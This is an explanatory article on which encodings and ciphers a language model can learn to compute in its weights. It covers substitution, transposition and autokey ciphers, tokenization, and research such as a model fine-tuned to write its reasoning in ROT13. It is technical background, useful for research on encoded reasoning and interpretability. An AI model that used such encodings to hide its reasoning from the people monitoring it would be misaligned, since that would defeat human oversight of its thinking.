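# Which encodings a language model can learn to compute internally through fine-tuning

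## What it means for a model to compute an encoding in its weights

An encoding is any reversible rule that turns a text into another text, such as writing a message backwards or replacing every letter with the one after it in the alphabet. A cipher is an encoding whose rule depends on a key, a secret value that selects one rule from a family. For example, if the family is "shift every letter by a fixed amount", a key of 3 selects the rule that shifts every letter by three places. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn to read and write some encodings from examples. They learn simple letter substitutions fairly easily. Rules that carry information from one letter to the next are harder, and there are good reasons to expect that models can't learn the ciphers that protect bank transfers at all. Which encodings a model can learn depends on how it computes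 each word it produces and how training can change that computation.

### From text to next token

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes as a fixed stack of layers. Before the first layer, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are usually chunks of several letters. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through each layer in order.

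Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. For each position i, attention computes a score for every position j up to and including i, then converts the scores into weights α(i,j) that add up to one. Position i receives the weighted sum Σ α(i,j)·v(j), where v(j) is information from position j. Attention is the only way information moves between positions. The feed-forward step applies the same small function to each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and picks one.

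A forward pass is one run of the model, from input to next token. The number of layers is the same whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand, so a longer input adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with constant-depth circuits. To write a sentence, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again.

The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the scores and the functions. Developers set them by gradient training. They run the network on example text, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Pretraining does this on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and afterwards the weights stay fixed.

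Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned an open model with 70 billion weights to write out its reasoning in ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. None of the open models they tried did this when prompted, even on a question as easy as the capital of Hawaii. They collected the model's own English responses, converted the reasoning in each to ROT13, and trained the model on the resulting 85,500 examples for about 25 hours on five graphics processors. The fine-tuned model reasoned in ROT13 and still answered in English. On 50 questions that required it to identify a famous person and then the state where that person was born or died, its encoded reasoning named the right person 73.5 percent of the time and the right state 83.7 percent of the time.

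### Four places where the work can happen

When that model writes a word in ROT13, it does the conversion in its weights, meaning that learned parameters carry it out inside forward passes, with no written steps or external program. Fang and Marks partly observed this using the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the vectors in its middle layers. There they often found the English form of the word that the model was about to write in ROT13. The match was best around layer 58 of 80, so the switch into cipher seems to happen in the later layers. *ALICE* (2025), a transformer for solving cryptograms, is an even clearer case. It decrypts an entire ciphertext in one forward pass, whereas earlier networks produced the solution letter by letter.

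A model can also work out a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with 9.5 million weights on prompts that alternate each cipher letter with its plain letter. Every prompt used a new random substitution from 26! (about 2^88) possibilities, too many to memorise. On new keys, the model's accuracy rose as the prompt supplied more pairs, and was slightly higher than that of a classical method that fills gaps with the most common unused letter. Like Fang and Marks's model, this transformer does the work inside forward passes. But Fang and Marks's model stores one cipher permanently in its weights, whereas the transformer's weights store a general method for inferring a key from the prompt, and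 the key is not kept afterwards.

In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps as text, such as "L becomes O" for a shift cipher, and then reads them back. Each written token adds another forward pass, so the model can take more successive steps on larger problems. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) gave five pretrained models a set of elementary tasks such as counting and bracket-matching. Without written reasoning, the models reliably solved only the tasks that amount to finding a single item in a list. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size, 128.

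Finally, a model can write or call an external program and copy down the result. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, on the same shift-cipher tasks in several of these ways in December 2024. On English text at a shift of 6, GPT-4o got 11 percent of the texts entirely right when told to give only the answer, and 40 percent when the prompt didn't restrict what it wrote. Adding fifty solved examples to the prompt barely changed the answer-only results. When the prompt asked for a Python function along with the answer, every function ran and gave the correct output, but the answers GPT-4o wrote beside its functions were no better than under the other prompts. Writing a correct program for an encoding is therefore not evidence that a model can compute the encoding in its weights.

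How much a given model can do without a program has to be measured. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer a range of tasks without tools and recorded which ones they failed. A simple classifier, given a model's internal vectors from before the first word of output, predicted the failures with a score of 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one group of tasks, the model had all the rules and facts it needed, and the hard versions differed from the easy ones in the number of steps to trace. Handling a long message in a cipher with a known key is a similar task.

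### Encoding, decoding, and solving problems in code

Encoding a text in a cipher, decoding it, and solving a problem while reading or writing only cipher are separate abilities, and a model may have one without the others. In Musawi and Lu's tests with the open-ended prompt, GPT-4o decoded 80 percent of English texts correctly at a shift of 6 and encoded none, but it wrote out the letter mappings only when decoding. With the answer-only prompt, over shifts of 6, 9 and 12, it did better at encoding, with a character error rate of 30 percent compared with 55 percent for decoding. The gap under the open-ended prompt was therefore probably due more to the written steps than to a difference in difficulty between encoding and decoding.

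In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) found a gap that is harder to explain away. They scrambled the alphabets of ten languages, including German and Telugu, to create languages that no model had seen, and gave GPT-5.1 word lists, sample translations and notes on grammar. These materials helped it translate into English, but in the other direction they achieved little more than word-by-word substitution. On a measure that counts translation errors, 11.9 percent of the translations into English scored better than the worst possible mark, compared with 1 percent of those out of English. Bafna and colleagues find this unsurprising because a reader can work out some of the meaning by arranging the known words in a sensible order, while a writer also needs the grammar. On multiple-choice questions in the scrambled languages, GPT-5.1 did best when it first translated them into English,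 even though it had the same materials when it didn't.

All of that concerns rules supplied in a prompt, but the difference remains after fine-tuning. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2026) fine-tuned and prompted up to ten models on 28 ciphers, and found that models could translate ciphered text accurately and still lose accuracy on maths problems when they had to reason in the cipher.

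### Expressible, learnable, length-general

A model fine-tuned on a cipher may never reach acceptable accuracy. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) considers three possible reasons for this kind of failure. The model may have overfitted its training examples, gradient training may be unable to find weights that work, or no such weights may exist.

A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable if gradient training finds such a setting from a feasible amount of data and computation. A learned solution is length-general if it behaves correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. A model may fail on an encoding because any one of these properties is missing, and the failures can look alike from the outside. For texts up to some fixed length, a large enough network could store a table of every input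 with its output, so expressibility is a more meaningful question when one network of fixed size must handle every length.

Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on tasks that pull the three properties apart:

- **Majority** asks whether more than half of the symbols in a string are 1s. The networks learned it, and some that had trained on lengths of 8 to 32 still solved it at 256.
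- **Bracket-matching** with shallow nesting went well at every length up to 256 when the training data covered that length. After training on lengths of 8 to 32 only, none of the 27 network designs stayed accurate all the way to 256.
- **Parity** asks whether the number of 1s is odd. Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer transformer by hand that computes it for every length, so parity is expressible. Yet the four-layer networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained reached only 50 to 59 percent accuracy at a length of eight, and that was on their own training examples. Overfitting cannot explain this; the trouble lies in the search for weights.
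- **Reachability** asks whether a path connects two points in a graph. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer of fixed depth can express it for all sizes.

The reachability networks failed even on graphs of eight points. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it, because a lookup table could solve the task at one small fixed size, so the failure must have some other cause. "Not learnable" means not learned within a given training budget, which in these experiments was at most 65,536 examples. One of the graph tasks that the networks failed became learnable when the researchers supplied more detailed correct answers during training.

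### One word in four ciphers

Ciphers differ in what they require a network to do, which we can illustrate with the word LETTER. If we number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, the word becomes 11, 4, 19, 19, 4, 17. Addition wraps round, so 25 + 1 gives 0.

A Caesar cipher with a shift of 3 adds 3 to each letter's position in the alphabet, so LETTER becomes OHWWHU. The double T becomes a double W, and every E in any message becomes an H.

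The Vigenère cipher repeats a keyword under the message and adds the two letter by letter. The keyword DOG (3, 14, 6) turns LETTER into OSZWSX. The two Ts become Z and W, but both Es become S because they are three places apart and so are added to the same keyword letter.

A transposition reorders the letters of a text without changing them. For example, writing LETTER in two rows of three, LET above TER, and reading down the columns gives LTEETR. Each output letter is a copy of one input letter, but which one depends on both the output letter's position and the length of the text, since a longer text fills more rows.

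An autokey cipher starts from a short key and then uses the message itself as the rest of the key. If the starting letter is D, the key for LETTER is DLETTE, and adding the two letter by letter gives the ciphertext OPXMXV. Encoding a letter requires that letter and the one before it, both of which are in the input. But to decode, the receiver must subtract D from O to get L, then subtract L from P to get E, and so on, so an error in one letter makes every later letter wrong. The last letter is V − X + M − X + P − O + D, which involves the whole ciphertext. The letter just recovered is a running state, a value that changes at each symbol and determines how to decode the next one.

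| Cipher | LETTER becomes | Input symbols behind one output symbol | Does position matter? | Running state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, shift 3 | OHWWHU | 1 | No | None |
| Vigenère, keyword DOG | OSZWSX | 1, plus a key letter | Yes, in a cycle of three | None |
| Transposition, rows of three | LTEETR | 1 | Yes, and so does text length | None |
| Autokey, starting letter D | OPXMXV | 2 to encode (1 for the first letter); all so far to decode | Only for the first letter | The previous plain letter |

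A modern block cipher such as AES is at the far end of the scale. AES encrypts 128 bits at a time through ten or more rounds of substitution, rearrangement and mixing with the key. After the last round, every output bit depends on every bit of the block and the key, and changing one input bit flips about half of the output bits.

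## Substitution: each symbol replaced by a fixed other

A substitution cipher replaces each symbol with the same other symbol wherever it appears. For letters, the key is a table with 26 entries. For tokens, the table has an entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, typically tens of thousands or more. To convert a symbol, a network only has to store the table. It doesn't need to use the surrounding symbols, count positions or carry anything forward. A transformer already has tables of this kind at its input and output.

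### Swapping rows in the first and last steps

Before the first layer, a model replaces each token t with E(t), its row in the embedding matrix E. The layers get no other information about which token t was. After the last layer, the model scores each candidate t for the next token by taking the dot product of the final vector h with U(t), the candidate's row in the output matrix U. A higher score means a higher probability.

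Suppose that a substitution π replaces every token t with π(t). We can make an English model work in this cipher by moving each token's rows to its substitute:

E′(π(t)) = E(t) and U′(π(t)) = U(t)

If the cipher replaces "dog" with "table", then "table" gets the rows that "dog" used to have. The layers then receive the same vectors from a ciphered text as they did from the plain text, and the score that used to go to "dog" goes to "table". The altered model therefore gives every ciphered text the same probability that the original gave its plain version. The layers haven't changed, so none of them are needed to decode the cipher, and the altered model works on any text length that the original could handle.

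A Caesar cipher with a fixed shift is a substitution table, even though people usually describe it with arithmetic. So is an affine cipher, which multiplies a letter's number by a, adds b and wraps round at 26. The multiplier must share no factor above 1 with 26, or two letters would end up with the same substitute. With a = 3 and b = 1, LETTER becomes INGGNA. A network trained only on this key can store A→B, B→E, C→H and so on without multiplying. There are 312 affine keys and about 4 × 10^26 possible letter tables, but each table has only 26 entries. Pretrained models handle some shifts better than others, which has to do with how common each shift is on the web.

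A fixed substitution is clearly expressible, but gradient training may not find the row swap. Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) came close to testing this directly in *Oolong*. They shuffled the rows of the embedding matrix in RoBERTa and two similar language models, so that each word got another word's vector. The layers then received the same input as they would from text in a token substitution cipher. The researchers next fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks. Scores stayed far below normal, even when the models first trained on 15 million tokens of additional text. The same models adapted fairly well when the researchers rearranged English phrases to follow French or Japanese word order.

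This result shows that training can struggle to find a solution that takes one line to write down. A token table may still be learnable, since these models were small by today's standards and 15 million tokens was only about 0.45 percent of RoBERTa's pretraining data. Training probably struggles because it corrects a row of the input matrix only when that row's token appears in the text, and most tokens are rare. An alphabet of 26 letters avoids this problem because even a short book contains every letter many times.

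Swapping rows also works only if everything the model reads and writes is in the cipher. The ROT13 model that Fang and Marks trained reads a question in English, reasons in ROT13 and answers in English. In ROT13, "be" becomes "or", so a single row would have to represent both the English word "or" and the ciphered "be", and the layers would have to use context to tell them apart. Fang and Marks left both matrices unchanged and trained only small additions to the layers, so this model must do its conversion inside the layers. It answered 72 percent of the fifty test questions correctly. Its reasoning contained frequent spelling errors, such as "clarisa bart" for Clara Barton, but these didn't seem to affect its accuracy.

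### One table or any table

Fine-tuning on ROT13 teaches a model one substitution table, which can't decode text written with a different key. To handle any key, a model has to work it out from the text.

The task is easiest when the prompt includes part of the key. In the experiment by Korrapati and colleagues, each cipher letter in the prompt came with its plain letter. Attention can solve most of the task by finding an earlier occurrence of the same cipher letter and copying the plain letter that followed it. For a letter that hasn't appeared yet, the model has to guess, and knowing which letters are common in English helps. Korrapati and colleagues checked how much their network relied on English by giving it strings of random letters. Its accuracy stayed close to that of the simple methods they compared it with, although it needed more pairs than it did for English. On English text,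 it was also only slightly better than a program that only looks up pairs it has already seen. The experiment therefore shows that a small transformer can learn to use a key given in its prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the network can break codes.

A solver with no plain letters to go on has to use the statistics of the language, such as the fact that E is common and Q is nearly always followed by U. In *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?*, Aldarrab and May (2020) first trained an ordinary transformer of about 44 million weights on two million texts, each with its own random key. It got 71.75 percent of the characters wrong on new ciphers of 256 characters. They attributed this to the embedding, which gives each letter a fixed vector even though the letter's meaning changes with every key. They then replaced each cipher letter with its frequency rank in the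 text, with 0 for the most common letter, 1 for the next, and so on. With this change, the transformer made no errors at 256 characters and got 1.44 percent of characters wrong at 32.

*ALICE* casts doubt on that explanation, because it solves ciphers with unseen keys using ordinary fixed embeddings and no frequency ranks. The main version has 12 layers and 85 million weights. It trained for about 12 hours on one graphics processor, using half a million English quotations of 15 to 300 characters. The program enciphered each quotation with a new random table and left spaces and punctuation unchanged. On test texts shorter than 128 characters, the network got 1.09 percent of characters wrong on average, compared with 7.68 percent for Aldarrab and May's method. On longer texts it got 0.06 percent wrong. A version that computed new embeddings for every text was no more accurate.

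Most of the remaining errors are in very short texts. The network often makes five or more mistakes on texts shorter than about 30 characters, and no method could avoid this entirely, since several English sentences may fit such a short ciphertext. Once texts reach about 75 characters, more than 90 percent have at most one error.

It isn't clear why this network succeeded where Aldarrab and May's first attempt failed. One difference is that it predicts all the letters in a single pass, not one after another. Another is that it averages its vectors for all occurrences of a cipher letter before choosing the plain letter, so every X in a text must be decoded as the same letter. This builds in part of the idea of a substitution table. A second version also prevents two cipher letters from getting the same plain letter. It was slightly less accurate, with an error rate of 1.27 percent on short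 texts, but its key is easy to read off.

The number of different keys in training determines whether such a network learns particular tables or a general method. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the amount of training constant and drew the keys from pools of 10 to 10,000. A network trained on 1,000 keys didn't solve new ciphers reliably, while one trained on 1,500 did. All the networks reached a low error on their training texts, but those that failed on new keys reached it much faster, which suggests that they had memorised the training keys.

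How much text a solver needs depends on the number of symbols. Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained a transformer that gives each symbol a new random vector at the start of every text, so that no symbol can have a meaning in advance. The ideal predictor under these conditions considers every possible key π:

p′(next | text) = Σ_π p(π⁻¹(next) | π⁻¹(text)) · P(π | text)

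The first factor is an ordinary language model's prediction if π were the key, and the second is how plausible π is given the text so far. Huang and colleagues proved that with d different symbols, after roughly d/ε⁴ symbols of text, ignoring logarithmic factors, this predictor comes within an average error ε of one given the key. A network with 150 million weights, tested on an alphabet of 128 characters, had nearly recovered the key by the end of a 512-character text. A small second network, trained to read the key from the first network's internal vectors, was right for 99.6 percent of the characters it covered. Progress was much slower with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, because 512 tokens of text contain only a small part of it. A general method for solving any substitution table is therefore practical for letters but needs far longer texts for tokens.

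General-purpose models don't seem to pick up this skill from pretraining. Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, texts in their scrambled alphabets and asked it to guess the language, identify the kind of cipher, decipher the text and then translate it. Across 150 texts in five languages, the deciphered versions had almost nothing in common with the originals, and the model consistently mistook ciphered Hindi, French, Turkish and Telugu for English. Bafna and colleagues allow that a model trained for the task, or given more ciphertext, might succeed. *ALICE* reports a similar failure by GPT-5 on a puzzle whose solution was SIMPLICITY SAVES STRENGTH. After more than a minute of reasoning, GPT-5 answered UNDERSTAND YOUR LIMITS, in which the second and third words are too short, while the paper's own network got two letters wrong.

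### Replacing words in a prompt

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, tested whether ordinary language models can learn a token substitution from a prompt alone. (This is not the Fang who worked with Marks.) They gave the models solved examples of standard tasks and swapped a fraction of the vocabulary for other tokens of similar frequency. In the reversible version, each token always had the same substitute. In the irreversible version, every occurrence got a new random substitute, so there was no fixed mapping to learn. Both versions altered the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy comes from the consistency of the substitution.

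In two of the four tasks, SST-2 and Amazon, a model classifies a review as positive or negative. In HellaSwag it chooses the best ending to a passage, and in WinoGrande it identifies what a pronoun refers to. Where possible, the researchers chose prompt examples that contained the test question's substituted tokens. The table gives accuracy on the reversible version minus accuracy on the irreversible one, in percentage points, with 20 examples in the prompt.

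| Task | Share of vocabulary swapped | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon | 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The gains are small but appear in most combinations. More examples helped on the review tasks. With 50 examples, Llama's gain on Amazon rose to 10.1 points. A larger Llama with 70 billion weights was more accurate on both versions, but its gain was no bigger.

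A model can improve without recovering the original words. If "table" always stands for "wonderful", it will appear often in positive reviews, and a model can learn to associate "table" with positive reviews without connecting it to "wonderful". Consistent substitution also preserves repetition, so a passage and its correct ending may still share words. To look for decoding more directly, Fang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 8-billion-weight Llama. They swapped 30 common words for 30 others and looked at the position just before each swapped word. As the prompt went on, the deeper layers came to rank the substitute above the original word. This trend did not appear in the irreversible version.

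The researchers call this evidence promising but weak. It shows that the model had learned to predict the cipher word where the original would normally go. This is consistent with decoding, but a model could also learn where "table" tends to appear in these texts without representing it as "wonderful". Several more advanced methods of reading the layers gave no clear result.

### Decoding early and encoding late

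If a model can't convert the cipher in its embedding and output matrices, a natural hypothesis is that its layers do the conversion instead. The early layers would turn ciphered tokens into the vectors that plain text normally produces. The middle layers would process these vectors as usual, and the last layers would convert the result into cipher. A new cipher would then be easy to learn, since fine-tuning would only need to change the early and last layers and could leave the model's knowledge intact. However, the conversion would take up layers that the model could otherwise use to solve the problem.

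The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from the ROT13 model. Besides using the logit lens, Fang and Marks recorded the model's vectors after it read a name in plain English, such as Sally Ride, and subtracted its vectors for unrelated words. They used the result as a representation of Sally Ride and compared it with the model's vectors at each point in its ROT13 reasoning. The match was strongest where the ciphered text discussed her. It stood out most at around layer 20 of 80 and then slowly faded, while the logit lens peaked much later, at layer 58.

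By about a quarter of the way through the network, then, ciphered text has vectors much like those of plain text. If we treat the two peaks as boundaries, decoding takes at most about 20 layers and encoding at most about 22, which leaves roughly 40 in between for reasoning. Both upper limits are loose, because training didn't reward the model for converting the text in as few layers as possible, and the same layers may well do several jobs at once.

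Fang and Marks point out that their training method may have favoured this arrangement. They trained the model on converted copies of its own English reasoning and limited fine-tuning to small weight changes, which makes it easier to keep the old representations than to build new ones. A model that developed a code during reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without supplying text to imitate, might use vectors that look much less like English.

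*CryptoX* (2025) tested models on exam questions with a few words in code, and used the logit lens to track the decoded words and the possible answers through the layers. The hypothesis suggests that the decoded words should appear first, but they were most visible in the last layers, at about the same point as the second of two peaks for the answers. The logit lens may be part of the reason. It only detects information that already looks like an output word, and in the ROT13 model its signal peaked almost 40 layers after the fingerprints did. The decoded words may have been present earlier in a form it couldn't detect, but the *CryptoX* results don't show that they were.

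Models' performance on ciphers suggests that they often decode text incompletely inside their layers. If a model could fully decode a text in its early layers, solving a problem in cipher should be about as easy as solving it in English, except that fewer layers would remain for the problem itself. But GPT-5.1 did better on the scrambled languages after translating them, and the models that Guo and colleagues tested lost accuracy when reasoning in ciphers they could translate well. The ROT13 model shows that decoding inside the layers can work well enough for simple questions when fine-tuning has stored the substitution table.

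Working out an unknown key takes much more depth than applying a known one. *ALICE* read off the model's prediction after each layer and found that the early layers mostly get the letter frequencies right and the later layers build words. On the test sentence "It takes no imagination to live within your means," the version with the one-to-one table still had "iralination" for "imagination" after nine of its 12 layers, and it got the whole sentence right only after the tenth. Smaller versions with two to eight layers levelled off at higher error rates, but they were also narrower, so depth may not be the only reason. A network of this size would have few layers left to process the text after deciphering it.

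### When the tokenizer cuts up the letters

The networks in Korrapati et al. and *ALICE* use one token per letter. A chatbot's tokenizer cuts text into chunks that are common in ordinary writing, and ciphered text contains few of them. It might keep LETTER as a single token but cut the Caesar version, OHWWHU, into OH, WW and HU. The same cipher letters could be cut in different places in another word. A table of 26 letters therefore doesn't produce a table that matches each plain token with one cipher token, and swapping rows no longer works.

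To read OHWWHU, the model has to map OH to LE, WW to TT and HU to ER, then combine the results into "letter", a word it normally receives in one piece. To write the word in cipher, the model has to retrieve the spelling of a word it usually handles as a unit and keep track of how much it has already written. Ciphered text also takes more tokens. When Fang and Marks converted reasoning passages of up to 1,200 tokens into ROT13, they had to cut some of the results off at 2,048 tokens.

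Researchers can test whether a model recognises a familiar word in unfamiliar pieces without using a cipher. A string can usually be split in many ways, and a six-letter word has 32 splits if every chunk of it is in the vocabulary. The tokenizer always picks the same split, so the others rarely appear in training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) fed models ordinary text in random splits and in single letters. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8 percent with single letters. Splitting the text into letters improved Llama 3.1's results by up to 14 percent on some tasks that involve manipulating strings or understanding code, perhaps because it made the spelling more explicit.

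That robustness depends a lot on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages on six kinds of task. With random splits, performance fell by an average of 24 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent for Qwen3-8B and 10 percent for Gemma-3-12B. When the text was split into single characters, it fell by 41, 16 and 21 percent. Performance fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Within English, too, the models were more likely to get a question wrong under a random split if it had more tokens per word.

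Ciphered text is probably harder for the model than any of these languages, since the model has to learn what the chunks stand for as well as reassemble them. *Oolong* suggests that learning what they stand for is the larger problem. When Wu and colleagues reset all of RoBERTa's embeddings, so that the model had to relearn every token, it did no worse on English text split by a French or Dutch tokenizer than on text split by its own. Losing the embeddings did so much damage that poor splitting made no noticeable difference. With a letter cipher, a model that uses what it knows about spelling can learn 26 letter pairs and apply them to any chunk, but otherwise it has to learn OH, WW and thousands of other chunks separately.

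Fine-tuning can reduce the difficulty caused by how text is split into tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi trained models on text split in many different ways and found that this made the models more robust. Training on English alone also helped in other languages, and systematically selecting varied splits worked best. A simpler option for a cipher is to put a space between the letters. This usually makes each letter its own token and restores the table of 26 entries, but the text becomes several times longer and the model still has to assemble the letters into words.

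## Encodings that depend on position

To decode RETTEL, which is LETTER written backwards, a network has to use each letter's position as well as its identity. A substitution table can't decode it because the letters are already correct and only their order is wrong. Position also matters in the Vigenère cipher, where it determines which substitution table to apply, and in base64, a standard way of writing computer data as text, where it determines how to divide the bits.

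### Fetching a letter from a computed place

In a transposition, each output letter is a copy of an input letter from somewhere else. Attention is well suited to copying, provided that the network can work out where to copy from. If the letter for output position i is at input position s, the network can fetch it in four steps:

1. An early layer computes s from i and, for most transpositions, from the length of the text.
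2. The attention step turns s into a query, a vector that it compares with the position vector of every earlier symbol.
3. The score is highest where the two match, so nearly all the attention weight goes to position s.
4. The weighted sum is then almost exactly the vector of the symbol at s, which the remaining layers convert into the output.

A simple position vector is a point on a circle, p(j) = (cos θj, sin θj), so that each position is an angle θ further round than the last. If the query is β·p(s), where β is a number that the network learns, the score for position j is

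β·p(s)·p(j) = β·cos(θ(s − j))

This score is greatest at j = s, as long as the text doesn't go all the way round the circle. The attention weights are proportional to e^score, so a larger β concentrates them more. With twelve positions spaced 30 degrees apart and β = 50, position s gets over 99 percent of the weight. With a thousand positions on one circle, β would have to be about 340,000 to give position s the same weight, because neighbours are much closer together. Transformers can avoid needing such a large β by using many circles, some with large angles that separate neighbours and some with small angles that separate distant positions.

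The position signal also has to let the network get from i to s. To reverse n letters, s = n + 1 − i, and the network can get p(n + 1 − i) by reflecting p(i) and then rotating the result by the angle θ(n + 1). It can store this transformation as a single matrix if the text length is fixed, but it has to find n first if the length varies. Many recent models signal only the distance between two positions, which suits copying in the original order because the distance stays the same. When a model writes a reversed copy after the text, the distance to the next letter it needs grows by two with every letter.

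A network could try to avoid this arithmetic by searching the source for the letter it has just written and copying the one before it. That fails when letters repeat. After writing L and E from RETTEL, the network would look for the letter before E and find both R and T.

A columnar transposition needs more arithmetic. Suppose the message is SEND THE BOATS and the keyword is BIRD. The sender writes the message in rows of four under the keyword:

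| B | I | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | E | N | D |
| T | H | E | B |
| O | A | T | S |

The sender then reads down the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters: B, D, I, R. The columns are STO, DBS, EHA and NET, so the ciphertext is STODBSEHANET. Counting from 0, the letter at ciphertext position k comes from message position

s(k) = 4·(k mod 3) + q(⌊k/3⌋)

Here k mod 3 is the remainder after dividing k by 3, ⌊k/3⌋ is k/3 rounded down, and q lists the columns in reading order: 0, 3, 1, 2. For k = 4, both the remainder and the rounded quotient are 1, so s = 4 + 3 = 7. Letter 7 of the message is B, as expected.

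For twelve-letter messages, the network can store the twelve source positions (0, 4, 8, 3, 7, 11, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 10) instead of using the formula. This is a lookup table for positions rather than letters. A thirteenth letter goes at the bottom of the first column and moves the nine letters after STO one place later. To handle other lengths, the network needs either a table for each one or a way to do the division, and stored tables don't work for lengths missing from the training data.

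All this assumes the message already exists. A model that composes its answer directly in this cipher needs the ninth letter of the message before it can write the third letter of the ciphertext, so it must already have planned most of the sentence. A substitution cipher doesn't have this problem, because the model can encode each letter as it goes.

### Training on reordered English

Some of the best evidence on whether training can find reordering rules comes from a debate in linguistics. Noam Chomsky and others had argued that language models learn impossible languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 120 million weights. They took an English dataset of about 100 million words, reordered the tokens in each sentence, and trained new models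 from scratch on the result. The main reorderings were:

- **Random shuffle:** every sentence gets a new random order, which nobody can undo with certainty.
- **Shuffle by length:** all sentences with the same number of tokens get the same arbitrary order.
- **Local shuffle:** a fixed reordering applies within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens.
- **Even-odd:** tokens 0, 2, 4 and so on come first, followed by the rest. "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The sat the cat on mat". This is a columnar transposition with two columns.
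- **Reversal:** the whole sentence runs backwards, or only the part after a randomly placed marker does.

They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the shuffles by length and then the local shuffles, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Among the shuffles, even-odd and the three-token window came closest to ordinary English. The reversed languages were even closer to their own control. Each model trained on a shuffle by length also did better on its own shuffle than on others, so it had learned something about that particular order and not just which words occur together.

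Kallini and colleagues repeated the experiments without position vectors, and their main findings held. A transformer can get some information about order without these vectors, because each position attends to one more symbol than the position before it. These experiments therefore don't show how precise a position signal must be to fetch one exact symbol.

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same kinds of language, including much larger, pretrained models. The table gives perplexities, with the increase over the matching control in brackets. Each model family has its own tokenizer, so comparisons are safest within a column.

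| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.24 | 4.40 | 2.47 |
| Even-odd | 30.28 (+30.3%) | 5.06 (+15.0%) | 2.72 (+10.1%) |
| Shuffle by length | 36.79 (+58.3%) | 6.01 (+36.6%) | 2.89 (+17.0%) |
| Random shuffle | 42.73 (+83.9%) | 8.44 (+91.8%) | 3.44 (+39.3%) |
| English with marker | 21.00 | 4.20 | 2.33 |
| Reversed after marker | 23.08 (+9.9%) | 4.49 (+6.9%) | 2.40 (+2.9%) |
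| Fully reversed | 21.24 (+1.1%) | 4.18 (−0.5%) | – |

A reversible reordering loses no information. An ideal predictor would give each reordered sentence the same total probability as the original, so its perplexity wouldn't rise, and any gap for the reversible languages must come from the network or its training. With a random shuffle, even an ideal predictor has to guess an arbitrary order, so the gap can never close. Among the Qwen models, the random-shuffle gap grew from 33.6 percent at half a billion weights to 39.3 percent at 14 billion. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models relying more on meaning, which they think only the random shuffle destroys. The loss of information explains the difference without assuming anything about what the models understand.

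Their claim that large models master impossible languages is too strong for the shuffle by length. In the Qwen family, the gap for this shuffle stayed at about 22 percent from half a billion to 7 billion weights, and was still 17 percent at 14 billion. The large drop in perplexity between GPT-2 and Llama can't be attributed to size alone, because Llama had already trained on about nine trillion tokens.

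Linguists still disagree about whether language models distinguish possible from impossible languages. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) found that fully reversed Italian, Russian and Hebrew were easier for models to learn than ordinary English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the GPT-2 experiments to eight more languages, including Finnish and Greek, and concluded that the models fail to make the distinction. Full reversal is easy to learn because neighbouring words stay neighbours, so a model can learn to predict each word from the words that follow it in normal order, without converting the text back. Low perplexity on reordered text is therefore evidence that a model can work in that order, but not that it can translate between that order and the normal one.

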